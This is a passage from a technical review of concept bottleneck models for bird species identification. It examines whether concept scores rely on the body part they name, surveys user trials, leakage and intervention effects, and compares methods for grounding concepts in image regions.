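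How much harm this does depends on what people want from the explanation. Fourteen users hoped to become better at identifying birds themselves. For them, a true statement about the wing is useful whatever region the network used, and part names are easier to learn from than a coloured patch on the image. But one user hoped the system would point out features people had overlooked. A CBM that predicts a species' usual concepts from the bird's head can't do that, because its explanation only repeats what is in the labels. Users who would trust the app more when it was "looking at the right things" could also be misled.

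One user thought a heatmap showed why Merlin had mistaken a marsh wren for a house wren, because the map didn't highlight the white eyebrow that distinguishes the marsh wren. The explanation was sensible, but the researchers had designed the map themselves, so it contained no information about Merlin. The user knew this and may have been speaking hypothetically, but the example still shows how easily someone who knows birds can find a reason in a map.

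Two participants who knew about explanation methods asked whether the app really recognised concepts first and then the species. Most users are unlikely to ask this, since it takes some knowledge of how such models work. Another participant worried that a convincing explanation for a wrong identification would teach beginners something false.

People also value explanations enough to give up some accuracy for them. Participants in the HIVE studies said that for low-risk uses such as bird identification, they would require a model without explanations to be 6.2 per cent more accurate on average before choosing it. They said this after tasks in which the explanations had often failed to help them recognise mistakes.

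### Recent trials with concept models

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested concept bottleneck models with 12 skin specialists and 104 blackjack players. Each specialist diagnosed ten images with the help of a model that was right on seven of them. All the specialists could see and change the predicted concepts, and half also saw attribution maps. The specialists agreed with the model's diagnosis 80.0 per cent of the time with maps and 81.7 per cent without them. The difference was far from statistically significant, but with six people in each group, the test could have detected only a very large effect.

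Specialists with maps rated their understanding of the explanations higher than those without, at 4.2 out of 5 compared with 3.3. Since the maps had no clear effect on agreement, this could be an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people overestimate how well they understand something. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites earlier work that applies this idea to simplified explanations of AI systems. But the specialists with maps also got more diagnoses right, 81.7 per cent compared with 75.0, so they may have understood more. The groups are too small to show which interpretation is right.

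Showing people a model's concepts had a clearer effect in blackjack. Players with an accurate model followed its advice 84.5 per cent of the time when they saw its concepts and 79.8 per cent when they saw only the advice. With a less accurate model, the figures were 73.9 and 70.4 per cent. The players who saw concepts also made better moves, so they were right to follow at least some of the additional advice they accepted.

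Furby and colleagues saw signs of over-trust among the skin specialists. When the specialists left the concepts unchanged, they agreed with the model 81.8 per cent of the time, although it was right on only 70 per cent of the images. But the specialists may have left the concepts unchanged mainly on images where the model's answer looked right, which would make the high agreement reasonable.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (September 2026) reports the largest trial of a CBM on birds. Its 342 participants each classified ten photographs as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows, and the model was right on eight of the ten. Some participants worked unaided, while others saw the model's predicted species alone, with six concepts, or with six concepts they could change.

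| Help from the model | Birds classified correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 73 |
| Species only | 79 |
| Species and concepts | 82 |
| Species and concepts that users could change | 83 |

Both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unaided group, but not significantly better than the group that saw only the species. About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. Those who did classified 86 per cent of the birds correctly, significantly more than the group that saw only the species, though they may also have been more motivated.

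When the model was wrong, people who could change the concepts still classified 60 per cent of the birds correctly. They had only two species to choose from, so they accepted the model's wrong answer for the other 40 per cent. The equivalent rate in the HIVE study was 67.2 per cent, but the tasks are too different to compare directly. A second experiment, on fraudulent emails, gives better evidence that concepts can help people reject a model's errors. When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only its answer.

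Participants in the sparrow trial clearly compared the concepts with the photographs. They changed 33 per cent of the concepts the model had got wrong and only 5 per cent of those it had got right. When asked whether the model could outperform a novice, participants who changed concepts also rated it lower than people who saw only the species did. Seeing wrong concepts may have made them more cautious.

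But the trial doesn't test whether people are misled about which part the model used. Its photographs all showed every concept clearly. That made sense for testing whether concepts help people identify birds, but it excluded the photographs most likely to show a user that the model relies on a proxy. For example, if a model correctly labels a bird as having a striped chest when the photograph shows only its back, anyone looking at the picture can tell that the model didn't base the label on visible stripes.

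## Does it matter which region the model used if its answer is right?

Suppose a CBM correctly identifies a chickadee and correctly describes its wing as grey, but it inferred the wing colour from the bird's black cap. Whether this matters to the user depends on how they use the wing description.

### Inferring the tail from the face

Birdwatchers make the same inference. Someone who recognises a chickadee by its face can name the colour of its tail without seeing it and will nearly always be right. The workers who labelled CUB may have done this too. Saralajew and colleagues show a photograph in which only the head is visible, but the worker ticked concepts about the body and tail. They count this as a labelling error, and the worker may have been guessing.

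Correlated evidence from elsewhere on the bird can help even when the part is visible. Suppose a wing is in deep shadow, and its pixels make "black" only twice as likely as "not black", a probability of 0.67. If independent evidence from the head multiplies those odds by nine, they become 18 to 1, a probability of 0.95. A network that ignored the head would make more mistakes on typical birds.

A proxy on the bird also moves with the bird, unlike one in the background. Koh and colleagues pasted CUB's birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species one kind of background in training and a different kind in testing. An ordinary classifier misidentified 62.7 per cent of the test birds, while the three kinds of CBM misidentified 48 to 50 per cent. The CBMs got about 7 per cent of the concepts wrong, compared with 3 per cent on normal photographs. Koh and colleagues attribute the CBMs' advantage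 to several species sharing each concept, so that it appears against several backgrounds in training. Using concepts can therefore make a model more robust, but it doesn't guarantee that each score comes from the named part.

A birdwatcher can say that the tail is out of sight and that its colour is an inference, but a concept bottleneck model (CBM) can give "black tail" the same score whether the tail is hard to see or missing from the photograph.

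### When the list of concepts is too short

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the fullest defence of letting a model use more than its concepts. *Leakage*, which most researchers treat as a fault to remove, is information about the species that reaches the final prediction without being part of what the concepts mean. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If two species differ only in something the list leaves out, a model restricted to the list can't tell them apart, and few people will use a model that is much less accurate than an ordinary classifier.

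One experiment used only a random quarter of CUB's 28 groups of concepts, or 22 concepts. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) with very little leakage identified 47.6 per cent of the birds. A *hybrid CBM*, which gives the species layer 500 extra numbers with no assigned meaning, identified 73.3 per cent and predicted the concepts about as well as the first model did.

He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let $X$ be the photograph, $Y$ the species and $C$ the true concepts. Each concept's representation $\hat C_i$ has a part $\bar C_i$ that a correction overwrites and a remainder $R_i$ that it leaves alone, and $R$ stands for all the remainders together. The mutual information $I(A;B\mid D)$ measures how much $A$ reveals about $B$ to someone who already knows $D$. The conditions are

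$$\text{sufficiency:}\quad I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)$$

$$\text{localisation:}\quad I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$$

where $-i$ means all the concepts except $i$. Sufficiency requires the remainder to hold everything the photograph reveals about the species beyond the concepts. Localisation requires what a concept reveals about the species to sit in the part that a correction overwrites, so that the correction has its proper effect.

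These conditions don't hold automatically. When he trained the hybrid CBM in the usual way, correcting its concepts did not improve its species predictions. He therefore added a term, $L_{\text{int}}$, to the training error. This term is the species error when every concept is set to its true value. Under certain assumptions, minimising it is equivalent to maximising sufficiency. He has no direct way to train for localisation, but expects it to follow because networks tend to learn the simpler of two solutions.

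With the extra term, the hybrid CBM did respond to corrections. It shared an average of 4.31 of its five highest-weighted inputs for a species with the low-leakage CBM. A hybrid trained without the term shared 2.01 with the low-leakage model, and two low-leakage CBMs trained from different random starting points shared 4.45 with each other.

This is good evidence that a model can use extra information and still respond sensibly to its concepts. It doesn't show that using the wrong part of the bird is harmless, because "localisation" here means a place in the model's list of numbers, not in the photograph. A model could meet both conditions and still compute "leg colour: black" from the head. Espinosa Zarlenga considers worries about such shortcuts legitimate but leaves them aside because shortcuts affect neural networks in general. They do, but an ordinary classifier doesn't also output a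 leg colour that a user could take as a description of the leg in the photograph.

Whether the argument applies to the usual 112 concepts depends on whether the labels are class-level or image-level. Espinosa Zarlenga calls the set complete because each species has its own combination of class-level labels, while Saralajew and colleagues call it incomplete because the image-level labels identified only 37.5 per cent of the birds. Both are right about the labels they have in mind, but a user looking at a photograph is working with image-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be benign, but think one must first find out where the extra information comes from.

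### A blue jay with a yellow crown

A proxy works only while it occurs with the concept. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) broke that link by generating 38,400 pictures of CUB species, each with one attribute replaced by another, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

Bader and colleagues used FLUX, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a text prompt. When asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown, FLUX tended to produce an ordinary blue jay. The researchers therefore generated two pictures at once from the same noise. One prompt asked for the altered blue jay and the other for any bird with a yellow crown, an easier task for FLUX. At each step, wherever the noise predictions for the two pictures were similar, the software used their average for both. Where they differed more, each picture kept its own prediction. The threshold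 for similarity became stricter as generation went on, so the pictures developed together at first and separately later. The researchers then discarded the second picture.

They chose 33 species that a standard classifier had recognised in all 20 generated test pictures, and 45 attributes that a question-answering model could identify reliably in real photographs. For each pair of species and new attribute, they generated 500 pictures and kept the 50 in which the question-answering model was most confident that the new attribute was present. People then checked samples and rejected unreliable attributes and pairs, which left 768 pairs and 32 attributes.

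Only 17 of these attributes are among the usual 112 concepts, so the tests of CBMs use only those 17. The table shows how often each model predicted the new attribute, which was present, and the original one, which was no longer present.

| Model and training labels | New attribute predicted (%) | Replaced attribute still predicted (%) | Concept accuracy on CUB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM, class-level | 40.8 | 48.4 | 96.7 |
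| Joint CBM, class-level | 34.3 | 46.0 | 96.9 |
| Independent CBM, image-level | 32.8 | 26.4 | 85.3 |
| Joint CBM, image-level | 27.1 | 32.9 | 86.0 |
| CEM, class-level | 45.7 | 12.8 | 81.3 |
| People | 94.0 | 3.2 | – |

Bader and colleagues stress that every model detected the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. This comparison is harsh because most concepts are absent from most birds, so a reasonable model will tend to predict "absent". Comparing the first two columns avoids this problem. Both CBMs trained on class-level labels predicted the removed attribute more often than the new one, as expected if they recognised the blue jay and then predicted the usual blue-jay concepts.

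The CEM did respond to the change, but it may not be typical, because its concept accuracy on CUB was much lower than the 94.9 per cent Saralajew and colleagues measured for their CEM. Alshami and colleagues used the same pictures in their test of six newer models, described earlier.

Networks may do badly on generated pictures for reasons unrelated to proxies. The pictures can't be very strange, since people had no trouble with them and the standard classifier recognised the unaltered generated birds. Testing the CBMs on those unaltered birds would show how much of the loss comes from changing the attribute.

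Class-level labels can't be the only cause of the problem either. Bader and colleagues also tested CLIP and similar general-purpose models, which had to choose one attribute from a group or "none". These models chose the new attribute 39 to 47 per cent of the time and the one it replaced 18 to 27 per cent. Random choice would give 9.3 per cent for each.

Birds with unusual white feathers, hybrids and birds in moult may not look typical of their species. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) that infers a bird's features from its apparent species will tend to list the species' normal features for these birds. For a species outside its training set, it will tend to list the features of whichever known species looks most similar.

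### How a true correction can cause a wrong answer

Proxies can also interfere with interventions. The species layer in a sequential or joint CBM learns from the network's own concept scores, so its weight for "curved bill" depends on whatever that score tracks. Saralajew and colleagues point out that when a user corrects the score after looking at the bill, the new value has a different meaning from the scores the layer learned from.

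Suppose species A and species B both have curved bills, but A has a bold eyebrow stripe and B a faint one. The network computes its score $s$ for "curved bill" from the stripe and typically outputs 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B. The species layer can then separate them with

$$D=4s-2.6$$

where a positive $D$ means A and a negative one means B. For a typical A, $D$ is 1.0, and for a typical B it is −1.0, so the model identifies both correctly. A user looking at a B notices that the bill is curved and changes the 0.4 to 1. Now $D$ is 1.4, and the model changes its answer to A. The user entered a true value and turned a right answer into a wrong one.

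Independent training prevents this error because the species layer learns from the true concepts. "Curved bill" is 1 for both species, so it can't count as evidence for A over B. However, the model can no longer use the stripe to tell the two species apart when nobody intervenes.

Proxies can also make errors occur together. Suppose five concepts each add 1 to a species' score if the model gets them right and subtract 1 if it gets them wrong. If the model predicts each concept from its own part and gets one wrong, the score is 3. If it predicts all five from the head and misjudges the head, it gets all five wrong and the score is −5. Each correction adds 2, so the user has to correct three concepts before the score becomes positive.

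Concept scores carry information beyond the concept they name, and not only on CUB. Margeloiu and colleagues trained joint CBMs with only one concept to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. Depending on the concept, the typical error was 0.44 to 0.50 grades, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for a model given the concept's true value. The predicted concept must therefore have contained information about the grade that the true value doesn't.

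### Why corrections raised accuracy in 2020

Koh and colleagues nevertheless found that correcting the values CBMs predicted substantially improved their accuracy on CUB. They corrected related values together, such as all the wing colours, and chose the groups in random order. A large gain required correcting several groups, and the independent CBM improved the most.

This is compatible with the example above because the "true" values Koh and colleagues entered were class-level labels, with 0 for concepts that weren't visible. The species layer of the independent CBM had learned from these same labels, and each species has its own combination of them. Each correction therefore gave the layer more information about the species, in the form it had been trained on. It also replaced the old score, so it no longer mattered which region that score came from.

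A real user enters what they see, which often differs from the class-level labels. The independent CBM identified 76.0 per cent of the birds with no corrections. Replacing all 112 scores with the worker's answers for each photograph would probably make it much less accurate, since even the best classifier trained on such answers identified fewer than half as many birds. An expert would do better than a hurried worker, but their answers would still differ from the labels when a bird didn't match the usual description of its species. Koh and colleagues called their results optimistic because they had assumed that people make no mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same concepts.

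The X-ray results don't have this problem, because radiologists labelled each image individually. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 grades to about 0.3. But in a joint model trained with little weight on the concept error, replacing the predicted concepts with their true values slightly increased the grade error. Correcting concepts with image-level values can evidently help, provided that training has kept the scores close to the concepts.

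Other experiments also suggest that perfect values exaggerate the benefit of correcting concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports that correcting all concepts with perfect values raised a CBM's accuracy from 83.9 to 97.3 per cent on a synthetic benchmark about robots, but using an expert's values raised it only to 90.6 per cent. In the trials by Furby and colleagues, people's corrections often improved the accuracy of the concepts but not of the model's final answers.

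*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) links the effect of correcting a model's concept values to how well the model's internal evidence matches its concepts. Models with a better match improved more when given true values and worsened more when given false ones, so it matters more that users correct these models carefully.

### Accuracy that the displayed scores can't explain

A CEM's species prediction also depends on information that its concept scores don't contain, as the occlusion tests suggested. To measure how much, Saralajew and colleagues trained three linear classifiers to identify the species, each from a different output of the same model: the concept scores, the scores rounded to "present" or "absent", and the vectors that the CEM passes to its species layer. The figures are percentages of birds identified correctly.

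| Model and training labels | Model itself | From scores | From rounded scores | From vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, class-level | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| CEM, image-level | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 |
| CBM, class-level | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – |
| CBM, image-level | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – |

The scores left 7.2 points of the CEM's accuracy unexplained with class-level labels and 15.3 points with image-level labels. A linear classifier recovered nearly all of those points from the vectors, so the vectors contained information that the scores lacked.

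The CEM's smaller gap, 7.2 points, is less certain. The same method found a 3.6-point gap in a standard CBM, even though its species layer receives only the concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues think this may partly reflect the difference between training the species layer together with the network and fitting a classifier afterwards. A similar effect could account for some of the CEM's gap. With image-level labels, the CBM's gap was only 1.0 point, so the CEM's 15.3-point gap is much clearer evidence.

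Most users will read a list of concepts as present or absent. For the CEM trained on image-level labels, predicting the species from such a list gives an accuracy of 38.8 per cent, while the model achieves 67.5 per cent. The list therefore leaves out much of the information the model used to name the species.

That may be acceptable if the hidden information helps, as Espinosa Zarlenga argues. But the information remains after a user corrects the concepts, because the CEM computes both of a concept's vectors from the photograph. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added noise to photographs and then corrected every concept. The CEM was still significantly less accurate than on clean photographs. A standard CBM was equally accurate on both, because the corrections had replaced everything its species layer received. Hidden information that is useful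 on familiar photographs can therefore prevent a user from fixing the model's predictions on unfamiliar ones.

Even on ordinary photographs, Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions don't guarantee that corrections help. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that true corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. They also point out that $L_{\text{int}}$ only covers the case where the user has corrected everything. Furby and colleagues' participants made two or three corrections on average.

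Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid CBMs on 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With $L_{\text{int}}$, correcting all the concepts reduced the average species error, but in 91.2 per cent of the orders, the error at some point exceeded the error with no corrections. Adding a penalty for any single correction that raises the error reduced that share to 51.4 per cent, with almost no change in accuracy.

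The harm was usually slight. At the worst point in an order, the average error rose by 0.0054 with $L_{\text{int}}$ alone. If the error is the usual log loss, the probability given to the right species fell by about 0.5% of its value. This is a reason not to assume that every true correction helps, but it doesn't show that corrections on CUB are dangerous.

### Typical birds and particular birds

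A proxy does little harm when the user wants to know about the species. Someone who wants the name of a typical bird, or a reminder of what its species usually looks like, gets a correct answer whichever part the network used. But an ordinary classifier combined with a table of each species' attributes would serve this user just as well. Koh and colleagues' ordinary classifier was also slightly more accurate than their best CBM (82.5 per cent compared with 80.1). With the table, the user could also see that the description belongs to the species and not to the bird in the photograph.

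A proxy does matter when the user wants to know about the individual bird. A researcher recording moult, injuries or unusual plumage needs the model to report how a bird differs from what is normal for its species, and a species proxy gives the wrong value in these cases. A proxy also matters when the user is comparing males with females, or describing a bird that may belong to a species the model wasn't trained on.

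The region also matters, though less obviously, when a user checks a doubtful identification. Suppose the model calls a bird a western gull and lists eight concepts that all fit a western gull. The user would have eight pieces of evidence if each score came from its own part of the bird, but only one if all eight came from a mistaken impression of the head, and the concepts would fit just as well. The user can still compare the list with the photograph, but that exposes the mistake only if the bird's true species differs from a western gull in one of the listed concepts and the relevant part is visible.

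If a user corrects the model's concept scores, how much the region matters depends on how the model was trained and which values the user enters. It matters least in an independent concept bottleneck model (CBM) when the user's values match the species' usual description, because the corrections then replace scores that weren't based on the named part with values the species layer has learned from. It matters more when the species layer has learned from the network's own scores, when the user corrects only a few concepts, or when the bird is unusual. Users are probably most likely to make corrections when a bird looks unusual, which is also when corrections may be least reliable.

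## Can a model be made to use the part it names?

A score for wing colour depends on the wing only if it uses features stored at the wing's position in the network's grid and those features come from the pixels there. BagNet's small patches guarantee that features come from nearby pixels, but when Saralajew and colleagues trained a BagNet on class-level labels, its scores for other parts often came from the head. Most other remedies try to make the score use the right position, without constraining what the features at that position contain.

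### Prototypes in place of pooling

Huang and colleagues suspected that average pooling caused the low trustworthiness scores of standard CBMs, so they replaced it with 2,000 part prototypes. As in ProtoPNet, a prototype's activation is the score of its best match anywhere on the grid. Each concept score is a weighted sum of these activations. The researchers also added three terms to the training error.

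*Cross-layer alignment* compares the network's last grid, $z_d$, with an earlier grid, $z_s$, whose cells draw on smaller areas of the photograph. Let $\phi(z)$ be the table of similarities between every pair of cells in a grid. The term is

$$L_{\text{CLA}}=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big\lVert \phi(z_d^{(e)})-\phi(z_s^{(e)})\big\rVert^2$$

where $e$ is the width of the blocks of cells compared, and $E$ is 2. If a cell over the eye and a cell over the wing differ in the earlier grid, the term penalises the network for making them alike in the last one.

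*Cross-image alignment* flips or rotates the photograph $x$ and requires the grid $f(x)$ to flip or rotate with it:

$$L_{\text{CIA}}=\big\lVert f(\text{Aug}(x))-\text{Aug}(f(x))\big\rVert^2$$

This term can't keep features local by itself. It would be zero if every cell held the same summary of the whole bird and flipping the photograph didn't change that summary.

*Prediction alignment* acts on the concept maps. Let $k_c$ be the centre of the map for concept $c$, and let $G_1,\dots,G_T$ be groups of concepts that belong to the same part. Then

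$$L_{\text{PA}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_i\sum_{c\neq c'\in G_i}\lVert k_c-k_{c'}\rVert^2-\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_{c\in G_i,\,c'\in G_j}\lVert k_c-k_{c'}\rVert^2$$

The first sum pulls the maps for "wing colour: black" and "wing pattern: striped" together, and the second pushes wing maps away from head maps. The formula doesn't include the wing's true position, so maps that put all the wing concepts on the head and all the head concepts on the wing could have an equally low error. The information about position has to come from the concept labels.

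On ResNet34, the trustworthiness score rose with each addition:

| Model | Trustworthiness score (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 21.1 |
| Part prototypes | 43.2 |
| With cross-layer alignment | 52.4 |
| With prediction alignment as well | 64.1 |
| With cross-image alignment as well | 70.5 |

The three transformers improved too, from 12–14 per cent to 42–47.

In the first step in the table, the researchers also changed how they made the maps, from Grad-CAM++ for the standard CBM to the prototypes' own similarity maps for the new model. Such a change can greatly affect the measurement. When Alshami and colleagues measured the share of a standard CBM's positive attribution inside the annotated region on CUB, they got 28 per cent with Grad-CAM and 65 per cent with a variant called Guided Grad-CAM. The later steps, from 43.2 to 70.5, are safer to compare because the method stayed the same.

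A concept's map averages only its ten most important prototypes, but its score adds up all 2,000, so the map can leave out most of what makes up the score. For example, if the top ten contributed 0.5 each and the other 1,990 contributed 0.01 each, the prototypes on the map would account for only 5 of about 25 points.

Huang and colleagues therefore also tested the model by removing image regions. They set the pixels of the named region to zero and measured concept accuracy for ten groups of concepts, using versions of the model trained with and without the three alignment terms. The two versions were about equally accurate on whole photographs, but with the region removed, the version trained with the alignment terms became much less accurate. This is better evidence than the maps that training made the model depend more on the named region. However, Huang and colleagues describe no control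 in which they removed an unrelated part, so the aligned model may have just been more sensitive to black patches.

### Training the map itself

Jeon and colleagues worked without human concept labels. Their *locality-aware CBM* cuts the photograph into patches, uses CLIP to compare each patch with the text of each concept, and keeps the seven best-fitting concepts for each patch. Each concept has a prototype, and an auxiliary species-prediction task trains the prototypes of those seven concepts to match the patch. This produces a target map for each concept, showing where its prototype matches.

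Training then penalises the difference between this target and each grid cell's influence on the concept score. The formula for the influence is the same as Grad-CAM's, except that it keeps negative values. Jeon and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to test the finished model, so they judged it by nearly the same quantity they had trained it to improve.

On CUB, the new model's highlight contained the part's marked point 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 65.3 per cent for LfCBM, the better of the two earlier models. Some of this gain probably comes from a larger highlight. The highlight covered 51.2 per cent of the part's box, up from 37.6 per cent for LfCBM, but intersection over union rose only from 28.3 to 29.7 per cent. If these averages described one typical box, the highlight would have grown from 0.7 to 1.2 times the area of the box, and the share of the highlight inside the box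 would have fallen from about 53 to 42 per cent.

In their deletion test, which doesn't depend on the map, the new model kept 79 per cent of its concept score when the named part was blacked out, compared with 87 and 90 per cent for the two earlier models. The part mattered more to the new model, but most of the score remained without it.

In SL-CBM, Zhang and colleagues made the map part of the model. A *1×1 convolution*, which weights the channels of each cell without combining neighbouring cells, turns the grid into one map per concept. An entropy term in training favours sparse maps. The model then combines the maps with a summary of the whole image to produce the concept scores, so information from the bird's head can reach a wing score without passing through the wing map.

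The maps became more compact. On RIVAL-10, a set of everyday photographs with outlined attributes, 44.6 per cent of the highlighted area lay inside the outline, compared with 39.3 per cent for the best earlier model. Intersection over union was slightly lower, at 16.2 against 17.1.

For CUB, Zhang and colleagues used a different test. They multiplied each photograph by a concept's map, which darkens everything the map doesn't highlight, and measured how far the predicted probability of the correct species fell. The average drop was 4.2 per cent, compared with 6.8 and 7.9 per cent for two earlier models, so the highlighted regions contained much of what the model needed to identify the bird. But a map for "wing colour: black" that highlighted only the head would also do well, since the head is such a good guide to the species.

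### Twenty-seven photographs with marked parts

Ramachandram used CUB's keypoints to place the attention directly. The model starts from DINOv3, a transformer trained on images without labels, and leaves its weights unchanged. DINOv3 turns a photograph of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 patches, each with its own vector. Twelve learned *queries*, one for each body part, then decide how much weight to give each patch. For part $p$ and patch $n$, the weight depends on

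$$S_{pn}=\frac{Q_p\cdot K_n}{\sqrt d}+\log(g_n+\varepsilon)-\frac{\lVert\Phi_n-\mu_p\rVert^2}{2\sigma_p^2}$$

The first term measures how well the patch's key vector $K_n$ matches the query $Q_p$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. The second uses $g_n$, the model's estimate of whether the patch is on the bird, and the tiny constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite. The third lowers the weight of patches whose position $\Phi_n$ is far from $\mu_p$, where the part usually appears in a photograph. The spread $\sigma_p$ starts at 5 patches, so this term initially multiplies a patch's weight by 0.61 at a distance of 5 patches and by 0.14 at 10.

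A softmax turns these values into attention weights $A_{pn}$ that sum to 1 over the patches. The weights produce two results, a *part token* that summarises the patch vectors and a centre of attention:

$$T_p=\text{LayerNorm}\Big(\sum_n A_{pn}V_n\Big),\qquad m_p=\sum_n A_{pn}\Phi_n$$

where $V_n$ is a vector computed from the patch, and LayerNorm rescales the sum. A fixed table assigns each concept to one token. "Wing colour: black" can use only the wing token, whatever happens in training. Concepts for the size and shape of the whole bird have a separate token.

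This table doesn't link the wing query to the wing's location in the image, so Ramachandram added an *alignment loss*, which penalises the distance between $m_p$ and the part's keypoint when the part is visible.

Ramachandram varied the share of training photographs whose keypoints the model could use, to find out how many marked photographs this takes. The same photographs set the starting values of $\mu_p$. A hit means that the patch with the most attention is within one patch of the keypoint. A patch chosen at random would be a hit less than 1 per cent of the time. The results are averages over three training runs.

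| Photographs with keypoints | Attention on the part (%) | Species accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 86.4 |
| 27 | 52.8 | 88.5 |
| 54 | 60.1 | 88.7 |
| 269 | 65.6 | 88.8 |
| 539 | 67.0 | 88.8 |
| 5,394 | 70.4 | 88.9 |

With keypoints from 27 photographs, the model placed attention three-quarters as accurately as it did with keypoints from 5,394. Those 27 photographs can show at most 27 of the 200 species, so the queries must have learned something about wings and tails that carries over to other species. Presumably DINOv3's features already distinguish body parts, and the keypoints mainly serve to match each query to a part.

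The alignment loss controls only the centre of a query's attention. If a query's attention were split equally between the head and tail, its centre could fall on the back and satisfy the loss for "back". The table avoids this problem by counting the strongest patch instead, but the rest of the attention can still lie elsewhere.

Another comparison shows that concept scores can carry extra information about the species even when attention is well placed. Ramachandram trained the model both jointly and sequentially.

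| Training | Attention on the part (%) | Species accuracy (%) | Information about species in a concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 70.8 | 89.0 | 0.660 |
| Sequential | 64.2 | 77.1 | 0.321 |

The last column is the average mutual information between a concept score and the species. The joint model had better-placed attention, yet its scores contained about twice as much information about the species. Corrupting half of the concepts at random nearly destroyed the sequential model's accuracy but barely affected the joint model's. Ramachandram concludes that joint training encodes species information in the exact value of each score. Some of that information may come from the right part, such as a feather pattern that none of the attributes describes, but we can't determine how much from the placement of the attention.

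### What a patch of wing contains

A wing score can't use the beak token, so Ramachandram describes the grounding as structural. But each token summarises patch vectors from the end of DINOv3, after information has passed between all the patches. A vector at the wing's position may therefore also describe the head.

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured how much this happens in networks that included a DINOv3 of the same size. They divided each bird into parts with PDiscoFormer and computed each part's features in two ways. In *late masking*, the network processes the whole photograph, and the researchers then average the vectors inside the part's outline, much as Ramachandram's queries do. In *early masking*, they cut the attention links between parts in every layer, so a part's features can come only from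 its own patches.

They then trained a linear layer on each part's features to predict the attributes of all the parts. *Part specificity* is how much better a part's own features predict its attributes than the other parts' features do. If wing features predict wing attributes with an average precision of 0.40 and the other parts' features reach 0.38, the specificity for the wing is 0.02. Average precision measures how well the layer's scores rank photographs with an attribute above those without it.

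| Network | Late masking | Early masking |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 |

With late masking, features from the wrong part of the bird were almost as useful as features from the right part. Aniraj and colleagues call this *visual metonymy*, after the figure of speech in which one thing stands for another. Networks designed to keep features local did little better, with a specificity of at most 0.047 on CUB.

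The figures for early masking are also low, because the parts of a bird are correlated. On photographs of faces, where wearing a hat is only weakly related to smiling, DINOv3's specificity rose from 0.036 with late masking to 0.266 with early masking. The reported increase on CUB is around threefold, but it ranged from 1.2 times for MAE to 3.7 times for DINOv3, so the size of the problem depends on the network.

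This experiment shows what a new linear layer can extract from the features. It means that 70.4 per cent accuracy in placing attention can't rule out that Ramachandram's concept scores used information from the head, though it doesn't show that they did. Ramachandram tested the effect of correcting one part's concepts, which shows how the species layer uses them, but reports no test that hid part of the photograph.

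The same doubt applies to errors. In one photograph of a Tennessee warbler, the model's attention was on the right regions, but it gave wrong answers about the back, nape and beak, each with a probability of at least 0.97. Ramachandram attributes these errors to the step that judges colour. They could also come from information about other parts that had reached the image patches in those regions.

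### Removing regions during training

*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* presents EA-CBM, a model meant to use the part it names. The model makes a map for each concept and uses the map's average as the concept score. Two training terms use marked regions to put positive evidence in the right place. These terms don't stop features from mixing, so the paper adds a third, based on removing parts of the photograph.

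For a concept that is present, training replaces the named part with a mixture of blurred image, average colours and noise. It does the same to control regions of the same photograph. These are other marked parts of similar size, or copies of the part's outline moved elsewhere on the object. Let $\Delta_{\text{part}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}$ be the resulting changes in the raw concept score. For one control, the term is

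$$\rho(\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}-\Delta_{\text{part}})+\tfrac12\,\rho(-\Delta_{\text{part}})+\tfrac12\,\psi(\Delta_{\text{ctrl}})$$

Here $\rho(u)=\log(1+e^{0.25-u})$, which is small when $u$ is large, and $\psi$ grows with the absolute value of its input. Suppose removing the wing lowers the score for a black wing by 2. The error is then about 0.28 if removing the belly lowers the same score by 0.2, and about 1.66 if removing the belly lowers it by 2. Training therefore favours a score that responds mostly to the wing.

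Across six datasets, including CUB, EA-CBM's trustworthiness score was 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points higher than the best earlier model's. With concept labels and marked regions for only 5 per cent of the training images, it was still 3.4 to 29.3 points higher. The paper also reports that removal tests supported a more selective response. These tests are the most relevant kind of evidence because they compare the named region with controls.

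However, a network trained on altered photographs could learn to recognise the alteration. It could predict a black wing from the head, then lower the wing score when it detects noise where the wing should be. Such a network would pass a removal test that used the same kind of noise, even though the wing's colour had no effect on its score. Testing it with a kind of change not used in training, such as a recoloured wing, would expose this.

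### Separating the parts before the network mixes them

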